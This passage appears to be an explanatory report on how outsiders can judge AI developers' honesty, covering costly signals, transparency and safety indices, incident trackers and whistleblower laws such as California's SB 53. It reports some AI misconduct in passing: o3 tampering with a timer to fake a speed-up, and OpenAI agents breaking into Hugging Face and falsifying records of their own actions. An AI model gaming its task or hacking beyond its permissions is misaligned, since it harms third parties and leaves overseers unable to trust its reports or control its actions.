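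People do not always notice such differences. The political scientist Kai Quek, who worked out the four kinds of signal, tested them on 1,707 American adults. They read about a country that threatened war over territory and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) found that every kind of signal could raise credibility when its cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. The experiments measured what people believed, not whether those sending the signals kept their word. If the result carries over to companies, a small reducible cost might be the least costly way for a dishonest developer to look sincere.

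*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. Withholding a model is fairly hard to fake because the developer gives up sales. *Decoding Intentions* praised Anthropic for holding back its first Claude chatbot until a competitor had released something similar. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave the model only to selected technology partners because of its hacking abilities.

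Withholding a model as too dangerous also advertises it, and a developer short of computing power would lose little by limiting access. To judge how much the Mythos decision cost Anthropic, outsiders would need to know how many customers it could have served and what they would have paid.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits on military use more clearly harmed the company. A federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), though a separate ruling in Anthropic's favour still stands. The dissenting judge described the company's conduct as "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Keeping the limits despite this harm is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about them, but much weaker evidence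 that, for example, its benchmark scores are accurate.

Losses that look large today may also become small compared with the gain from breaking a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem for governments that promise not to use powerful AI against their adversaries. If the gain from breaking the promise could become enormous, an aggressive government can make it, wait, and then break it. The same applies to companies. A developer that would lose $1 billion in trust by breaking a pledge has good reason to keep it while breaking it would gain $200 million, but not once the gain reaches $20 billion.

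### Signs of honesty

Six practices indicate honesty fairly well by this standard: admitting facts that hurt the company's interests, keeping dated change logs, giving different audiences consistent accounts, correcting errors promptly, giving outsiders access without keeping a veto over what they publish, and leaving former staff free to speak.

Companies rarely make false statements that damage themselves, so a damaging admission is strong evidence that the admitted fact is true. How much it shows about the company's honesty depends on whether the fact would have come out anyway and how much the admission hurt the company. OpenAI apologised for its exit agreements only after a reporter had obtained them. Anthropic volunteered that some safety tests had finished three days late, but this did it almost no harm. OpenAI's disclosure that its staff had missed warnings before its agents attacked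 Hugging Face was both voluntary and damaging, so it is better evidence of honesty than the other two.

Where a developer reports unfavourable results also matters. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Anthropic reported several safety measures on which its new model did worse, including resistance to malicious instructions hidden in its inputs, but did so quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Someone who read only the summary would think the model safer than the full document shows.

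A dated log of policy changes takes little effort to keep, so having one is weak evidence of honesty by itself. Its main use is that anyone can compare it with archived copies of the policy and catch omissions. The company still chooses how to describe each change. Anthropic, for example, narrowed a security standard days before having to meet it, and recorded the change in its log but labelled it minor.

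Companies normally emphasise different things to investors, legislators and recruits. This becomes a warning sign when the accounts cannot all be true, or when each audience would have acted differently had it heard what the others were told. Outsiders can seldom compare the accounts until someone leaks a document, as happened with OpenAI's 2022 lobbying paper in Europe. The comparison is easier once a company lists on a stock market, because anyone can check its marketing against its prospectus, where false statements carry legal penalties.

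Correcting an error quickly is better evidence of honesty when the error flattered the company and outsiders were unlikely to find it. Even a dishonest developer would quickly withdraw a mathematical proof with a visible sign error. A developer deserves less credit for revising an explanation without telling readers, even if the new version is more accurate. OpenAI did this with its explanation of its agents' motives in the Hugging Face attack.

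Outside access loses much of its value if the developer can block publication. Suppose an independent review has an 80% chance of going well for an honest developer and a 30% chance for a dishonest one. If every review is published, a good one has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which raises a 50% belief that the developer is honest to 73%. Now suppose developers can withhold reviews. An honest developer still commissions one and publishes it whatever the result, but a dishonest developer commissions three and publishes only a good one. The dishonest developer has about a 66% chance of getting at least one good review, so the ratio falls to 1.2 and the belief rises only to 55%.

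Developers sometimes publish unfavourable findings from outside evaluators. ARI's *Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system card for o3 included METR's finding that the model, when asked to speed up a program, tampered with the timer instead. Publishing this counts in OpenAI's favour, but readers cannot know whether other findings stayed private unless the evaluator is free to say so.

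### Who is free to speak?

Former employees' freedom to speak is harder to fake than most of these practices because the company can't control what hundreds of people say. Outsiders first have to find out which former employees have that freedom. A forum post from mid-2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, proposed that former employees publicly state that they are under no duty to stay silent. The idea comes from internet companies, some of which post a statement that they have never received a secret government demand for data and delete it if they receive one.

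The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's exit agreements. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them, but this doesn't by itself show that most of the others were still gagged. If OpenAI had released 450 people, only about 1% of them had said so publicly, so a released person would stay silent about 99% of the time and a gagged person 100% of the time. One person's silence would then be almost no evidence of a gag. If 90% of released people said so publicly, silence would be ten times as likely from a gagged person as from a released one.

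Some former staff explained in replies why they had stayed silent. One had received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but still required them to keep the agreement secret, so they felt unable to mention the release until OpenAI gave permission. Another, who worked with METR, wrote that non-disparagement terms had mattered less than confidentiality agreements, the wish to be a neutral expert, and informal pressure. For example, companies could become less willing to work with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story, reported that about half a dozen former employees had privately confirmed their release.

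Silence is stronger evidence of a gag agreement when it comes from people whose job is to judge AI developers, because they have more reason to declare a conflict of interest. The post named several such people. Some replied that they had never signed an agreement and were taken off the list, so inferring one from silence is risky.

These statements also have a weakness. One commenter noted that US law makes it hard for the government to force people to say something false, but that private contracts may face no such limit. A future exit agreement could then require people to claim they were free. The METR commenter preferred an idea attributed to someone named Paul. A company would mark certain public statements as especially important, such as a promise to pause development at a given danger level, and employees could anonymously add corrections that appeared beside them. A company that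 expected its staff to contradict such a promise would be reluctant to mark it.

### Signs of manipulation

The most telling warning sign is probably a company hiding that a confidential agreement exists, as OpenAI did with its exit terms. A company may have good reason to keep the amount of a settlement private, but few honest aims require hiding the agreement's existence.

Short deadlines sometimes have innocent causes, such as a funding round that closes on Friday. Asking for more time is a simple test, because a company that expects its terms to hold up to a lawyer's review has little to lose by waiting a week. OpenAI failed this test with its exit agreements.

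One test of a denial is whether the accusation could still be true if every word of the denial were accurate. Altman's assurance that "vested equity is vested equity" left open whether OpenAI could stop people from selling it. Musk's denial that Grok had made naked images of minors left open whether it had made sexualised ones. Careful wording is only moderate evidence of manipulation, because honest companies also employ lawyers and avoid claims they have not checked. A follow-up question helps distinguish caution from manipulation, since an honest company can usually answer the broader question or explain why it cannot.

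Attacks on a critic's motives are weaker evidence of manipulation, because an honest company facing a false charge also has good reason to mention that its accuser is a competitor. Whether the company also answers the charge matters more. OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk was funding the nonprofits that opposed its restructuring, but the answer would not have shown whether their objections were right. xAI's automatic reply that the media lie did not address any specific charge.

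### Errors in weighing the evidence

Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If three witnesses know the facts separately and each one's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 27, which raises a probability of 50% to 96%. If two of them are repeating what the third told them, the ratio is still 3 and the probability rises only to 75%. The case against Altman in November 2023 lies between these extremes, because Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati were only partly independent sources.

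Counting disclosed failures can make the more honest company look worse. Suppose two developers each have ten safety failures in a year, and one discloses eight while the other discloses one. A reader who compares the totals will judge the candid developer eight times worse. It is safer to compare companies using measurements that outsiders made in the same way at both. Simula avoids this error by noting that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed similar declines, so Anthropic's admissions do not show that it is the less careful company.

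One episode is also a poor guide to character. In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause whether or not competitors did, and days later it gave up its Pentagon contract rather than drop its limits on surveillance and weapons. The company said the two decisions were unrelated, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). Someone who knew about only one of them would have thought Anthropic's commitments either worth little or very firm, depending on which one it was. Companies also change as people leave and the stakes grow. Patell and Guest warn that even a sincere signal can fail for this reason, because the people who sent it may not be the ones who later decide.

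Competitors are useful witnesses, but they are not neutral. If a rival would make an accusation 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise a 50% estimate that it is true only to 60%. This caution applies to Dario Amodei's leaked attack on OpenAI's account of its Pentagon deal. It applies much less to a dated document from a rival, because others can check whether the document is genuine and complete. It also applies less to a witness who stands to lose by speaking, as Sutskever did because of his stake in OpenAI.

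## How is conduct scored, and can the scores be trusted?

Several organisations have tried to assess developers' conduct for the public, some by grading companies and others by listing their breaches. Grades and lists count different things, so they can seem to conflict even when both are accurate. For example, OpenAI ranked first when Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, but it also has the longest public record of alleged breaches.

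### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed assessment is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year to create "reputational pressure" on developers. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

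The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey that they email to the companies. The evidence for this edition runs to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then grade each company from A+ to F against fixed standards rather than against the other companies. Each expert grades only the domains they know well and decides how much weight to give each indicator.

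The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Suppose three reviewers give a company a B (3.0), a C (2.0) and an F (0) for governance. The average is 1.67, just below the 1.7 needed for a C-, so the company gets a D+. It would have received the same letter if all three had chosen a D+.

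The table shows the overall results and the two domains that bear most on honesty.

| Developer | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | F | D | F (0.65) |
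| DeepSeek | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | D- | F (0.33) |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades, which appear to be rounded down. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute gives it a C+ in the text but a C in the table. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter grade, Anthropic would have a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would have a D-, and only Mistral would fail.

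### How much of the index concerns honesty?

The governance domain's four indicators cover a company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy it publishes, how good that policy is, and whether staff can raise concerns safely. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions, keeps its Seoul commitments and reports serious incidents to governments. These indicators bear on whether a company is candid, keeps its promises and refrains from punishing criticism, but none is devoted to whether its own statements are true. One of the benchmarks under current harms tests the honesty of the models rather than of the company.

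Other indicators have little to do with honesty. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. A developer could do neither and still be honest.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. This seriously limits the index as a measure of integrity, because a developer that lied convincingly about its safety practices would get a better grade. The reviewers partly made up for this by comparing what leaders said with what their companies did. They found gaps at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and one reviewer called Google "largely uncooperative on policy". Google DeepMind and OpenAI still received a B- for information sharing.

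The index also gives more credit for having good rules than for keeping old ones. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, and one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic nevertheless got the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-, because its framework was still the most detailed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) similarly compares the wording of twelve companies' frameworks, which shows what they promised but not whether they did it.

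### Measuring disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only how much information developers publish. This third edition of the annual index covers 100 items, such as where a company got its training data and how large its model is.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last with 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26.

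The fall in the average exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers made several items harder to satisfy and added four companies with low scores. The nine companies they had also scored in 2024 averaged about 50, although Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

OpenAI does much worse here than in the White House study. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. Despite its rank, Anthropic did not prepare its own report for the 2025 edition, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves.

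A low score is evidence that a company discloses little, not that it deceives people. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and xAI scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and design, but a company can have commercial reasons to keep these secret. IBM's high score shows that it published a lot, but not that all of it was accurate.

### Lists of incidents

Incident lists come closer to measuring integrity because they record what companies did wrong. In July 2024, Stein-Perlman published a page of "integrity incidents" at frontier developers on *AI Lab Watch*, a website run by one person. He had planned to compare the companies as well but gave up on that. In a discussion of AI Lab Watch, he explained that he had little confidence in his high-level judgements and that readers could easily make too much of the length of a company's section.

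Stein-Perlman thought the shortness of Google DeepMind's section counted only slightly in the company's favour, because he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and heard more about Anthropic. Companies that talk more about safety and make more commitments have more opportunities to break them. He knew of no integrity incidents at xAI, apart from Musk's personal conduct, but he attributed this to xAI's silence about safety and warned readers not to infer that the company was trustworthy.

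Stein-Perlman did put numbers on safety practices in a separate scorecard, but he had doubts about those too. He wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and called the scores and weights largely judgement calls. A reader commenting on his announcement post, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean. In reply to a similar complaint, Stein-Perlman said the numbers were much better than nothing. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it covers none of the events of 2026.

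In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files," a much longer collection about a single company. It draws on more than 200 sources, including accounts from dozens of former employees, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It covers the exit agreements, missed safety commitments, rushed product launches and directors' possible conflicts of interest.

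*New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) points out that the media had already reported much of this evidence. The collection makes the record easier to search, but its 200 sources should not be counted as 200 separate incidents, because several may describe the same event or rely on the same witness.

The groups said they had received no funding or other support from OpenAI's competitors, according to The Verge's *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* (2025). OpenAI declined to comment. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the collection an "archival project" that left readers to draw their own conclusions. But the groups were campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring, and the Tech Oversight Project's director, Sacha Haworth, said in the press release that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". Altman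 denies that he tried to deceive the board, and no court has found that he did. The documents in the collection deserve more weight than Haworth's summary of them.

Critics have compiled similar material about other developers. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay on an online forum, collects allegations against Anthropic, including that its leaders sound more optimistic about controlling AI than the company's published views on safety justify. *Artificial Guarantees*, a website by the campaign group ControlAI, pairs executives' statements with their companies' later actions. One entry contrasts Dario Amodei's support for government testing and auditing with Anthropic's lobbying against California's proposals. The tension is real, but the entry omits that Anthropic gave the California bill cautious support after legislators amended it. Without such context, a pair of short quotations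 can make an ordinary disagreement over a bill look like hypocrisy.

### Tracking written commitments

The Midas Project also runs Watchtower, which tracks changes to developers' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases, and the clearest is xAI's. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

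The case against Google depends more on inference. In its framework, Google promises to run new risk tests when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

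OpenAI's case is a dispute over the wording of its own framework. The company classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" for hacking ability, which seemed to trigger the framework's requirement for safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, did not find the text ambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before the model's release.

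The Midas Project is not neutral about OpenAI, which subpoenaed it in 2025. But outsiders can check each Watchtower case against a published rule, and the case Gallagher calls most important is about Anthropic, which withdrew its pause promise.

The xAI case also supports Stein-Perlman's warning about silent companies. In July 2024 he knew of no incidents at xAI. After the company published a numerical rule, outsiders found an apparent violation within days. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have no full framework, so a tracker of this kind has far fewer commitments to check them against.

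### Why OpenAI can come first and still have the longest list

| Assessment | What it counts | How it treats silence | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House study | Published evidence of keeping eight commitments | As failure | First of 16 |
| AI Safety Index | Experts' grades for safety practices | Usually as failure | Second of nine |
| Transparency Index | Published answers to 100 questions | As failure | In the bottom two of six long-term participants |
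| AI Lab Watch's incident page | Reported breaches | As a clean record | No ranking |
| Watchtower | Weakened or broken written policies | As a clean record | Among the companies with listed cases |

Suppose developer A makes 100 promises and keeps 90, while developer B makes 10 and keeps 6. Reporters and former staff discover eight of A's ten breaches but only one of B's four. A looks far better than B in a study that counts fulfilled promises (90 to 6), but much worse in a list of known incidents (8 to 1). Both counts are accurate, but neither gives the figure a stakeholder would most want, the share of promises broken, which is 10% for A and 40% for B.

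Like A, OpenAI makes many public commitments and attracts a lot of scrutiny. Nobody knows whether it also keeps most of those commitments, as A does, because nobody has counted them all.

The eight White House commitments also didn't cover what a company makes departing staff sign or what its chief executive tells the board, so OpenAI could score 83% for a period that included both the exit agreements and Altman's removal. The study is good evidence that OpenAI documented its safety work better than most of the other signatories, but it has little bearing on those two disputes.

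### How reliable are the scores?

The three assessments that give scores all rank Anthropic in the top two and Meta in the bottom two among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because all three rely heavily on the companies' own publications. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) likewise notes that the Safety Index grades are based largely on public material, supplemented by the survey.

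Companies also have an incentive to judge themselves leniently. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could force a costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but an outside grader who sees only the published result could not tell whether he is right.

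Missing evidence can distort scores even within a single domain. The Safety Index reviewers noted that Alibaba had retaliated against an employee who reported a sexual assault, and gave Alibaba Cloud a D- for governance. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation, but all three got an F. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at these companies. So an F can mean that a company has published almost nothing about its governance, which is fair to criticize but is not the same as misconduct.

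The survey adds to this problem. Google DeepMind and Meta could get credit for unpublished parts of their whistleblowing policies because they described those parts in their answers. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh, though its sexualised images of real people also hurt its grade. To treat Chinese developers more fairly, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese AI law, since companies in China face more binding rules and make fewer voluntary promises.

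The reviewers and the publisher have public positions on AI. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Another, Stuart Russell, is quoted in the Future of Life Institute's release *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* as saying that AI executives cannot show how they would prevent a loss of control. In the same release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants".

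These views probably affect the letter grades more than the ranking. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the overall score and is every leading company's worst domain. Without it, Anthropic would rise to a B- and OpenAI to a C+, but the top four would stay in the same order. A reviewer's dispute with one company is a bigger concern, because it could change that company's rank. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and received one of the company's subpoenas.

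Readers cannot check whether this made a difference, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, reported how often their two scorers agreed. Confidentiality protects reviewers from pressure by the companies they grade, but the institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers. One reviewer can be enough to change a company's overall grade. If four people graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI from a C to a B-, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.03, enough for a C+.

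Grades also go out of date quickly. The evidence for the July 2026 edition ends more than five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it omits that incident, the October dismissals at OpenAI, OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's pause in November. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had the same problem, and notes that scoring had finished before xAI released Grok 4.

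That 2025 edition also advised companies on how to improve their scores with "relatively modest effort". It recommended that Anthropic publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had, and Anthropic had done so by the next summer. This may show that the index works, since staff can now read the policy. But a score that is easier to raise is weaker evidence of a company's honesty.

### What a better measure would need

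A better measure would start with a complete list of promises, including those that companies kept. The list would include each promise's exact words, its date, the evidence that would count as keeping it, and a date for checking it. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power, for example, would come due in July 2027. If a company had 40 promises fall due in a year and kept 34, its rate would be 85%, whether or not reporters had noticed the six it missed. The list would need to mark openly revised promises separately, so that a company could not improve its rate by withdrawing a promise the day before the check.

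Stein-Perlman started a log of this kind in 2024. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, he argued that developers that identify a good action should announce it and, where relevant, show that they are taking it. But a log needs years of funding, and his depended on one person.

Staff surveys run by outsiders could reveal retaliation and internal dishonesty that never reach the press, but nearly everyone would have to reply. Suppose 60% of staff respond, and 80% of them agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The true share of staff who agree could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, because those who didn't respond might all disagree or all agree. With 80% agreement among respondents, at least 87.5% of staff would have to respond to prove that the company met the Future of Life Institute's 70% standard.

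The people doing this work would need funding from outside the companies they judge. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI developers, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free credits to use the companies' models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

The most direct test of honesty would be to draw a random sample of factual statements from each company's system cards, announcements and testimony, and check whether they were true and whether they misled. Random sampling would keep both critics and companies from picking the examples that suit them. But if 5% of one developer's statements were misleading and 8% of another's, checkers would need about 1,000 statements from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also need access to internal records, because outsiders cannot check many of the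 most important statements, such as how long a company tested a model.

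## What do laws, courts and audits change?

Regulators and courts can demand internal records that outside evaluators of AI developers never see. California gave its attorney general new reasons to demand these records with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law turns some voluntary safety promises into legal duties and protects some employees who report that a company has broken them.

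### Whom SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law focuses on catastrophic risk, which roughly means a foreseeable danger that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

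The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model tester would usually qualify, but a salesperson or an outside contractor would not.

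Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and honest statements. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but not proof. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not punish the employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. According to the 2024 complaint to the SEC, OpenAI's old contracts required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. SB 53 would now forbid applying such a term to these reports.

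Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Each month, they must update the person who made the report on the investigation and on any action taken in response. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report. Directors thus get some information without relying on the chief executive to pass it on.

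Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the law had narrowed who qualifies for its protections. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law with requiring a secure channel and workplace notices of employees' rights, but found it fell short overall. An older state law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected legal violation, so a sales engineer who reports to an agency that a developer violated its safety framework is still protected. The engineer has much less protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, which the Right to Warn signatories had complained about in 2024.

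### An invented whistleblower

Suppose Nora tests models for hacking ability at a large developer whose framework commits it to eight weeks of tests before every release. The company releases a model after six days of tests and says publicly that it followed its framework. Nora sends her test logs to the attorney general.

SB 53 protects Nora. She is a covered employee, and she has good reason to believe that the company broke its framework and made a false statement about it. She does not have to show that the model is dangerous. If the company dismisses her a month later for "poor communication", she can sue, but she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. An employer usually holds most of the evidence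 about its own motives, so this rule helps employees considerably. She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case runs, and the judge may make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

Now suppose she sends the same logs to an outside evaluator such as METR. SB 53 does not protect that disclosure, even if METR's staff would understand the logs better than anyone in the attorney general's office, so the company can discipline her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. If she had also written to the attorney general, the company would still have to prove that it would have dismissed her without that report, but her message to METR would make that much easier to prove. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni say that OpenAI objected to their contacts with outside safety organisations, and SB 53 would not protect those contacts either.

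California's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports under SB 53, but it is not on the law's list of recipients to whom employees can report with protection. An employee who wrote to the office would have to rely on an older state law.

### Whistleblower laws elsewhere

| Law | Whom it protects | Where they may report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to act | In force |
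| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in general | Managers and public bodies | In force; SB 315 adds audits of AI developers |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public | In force; covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Managers, federal officials and Congress | Proposed in May 2025; Congress has not passed it |

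Only the EU directive clearly protects some people who go public. They normally have to report to the authorities first and wait for a response, unless the danger is imminent or they have reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill would let a dismissed worker claim double back pay and void contracts that waive these rights. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

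### How a published framework becomes enforceable

Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety framework broke a promise but usually no specific law. A large developer in California now has four duties:

- to publish a framework that covers, among other things, its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights;
- to comply with that framework;
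- to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how far outsiders took part;
- to make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths as well as lies. It excuses a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless falsehood can still break the law. But a developer could mislead the public about a benchmark score, or about how its chatbot treats suicidal teenagers, without violating SB 53, because neither usually concerns catastrophic risk.

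A developer may also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It therefore cannot legally drop a safety rule without disclosing the change, but people who relied on the rule may not find out until a month later.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, so it takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes. A court ruling that a company had lied about its safety tests would probably cost the company more in lost contracts than in penalties.

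New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that SB 315 mainly adds a requirement for independent third parties to audit developers' safety practices every year.

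The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply, including by writing a safety framework, following it and reporting to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

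Older laws against deception cover more kinds of statement. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the US Federal Trade Commission's charges that it had deceived users about their control over personal data. It paid another $100 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's allegation that it had told investors user data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. Regulators could bring similar cases against an AI developer that lied to users about safety tests or described a known security failure to investors as hypothetical.

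### Enforcement so far

No penalty is publicly known under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. In September 2026 the Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, alleged that the company may have broken SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. Anyone can compare OpenAI's framework with its published documents, so this allegation should be easier to settle than most disputes about safety, though only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

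The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in SB 53, California's AI safety law, which did not require OpenAI to tell the state about an attack by hundreds of its own agents. State officials said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents arguably deceived their developer by falsifying records of their own actions, but the law counts such deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

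In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A year earlier, the company had sought exemptions from the same law.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, a social network in xAI's corporate group, €120 million, partly because its paid blue ticks misled users about which accounts it had verified. X appealed. The decision is stronger evidence of deception than any lawsuit still awaiting a ruling, but it concerns a website feature and provides little evidence about how xAI describes its models.

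### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August 2026 into the Hugging Face incident. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

Bonta set out his case in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He relies on two broad state laws. The Unfair Competition Law bars unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the community at large. He makes three main allegations:

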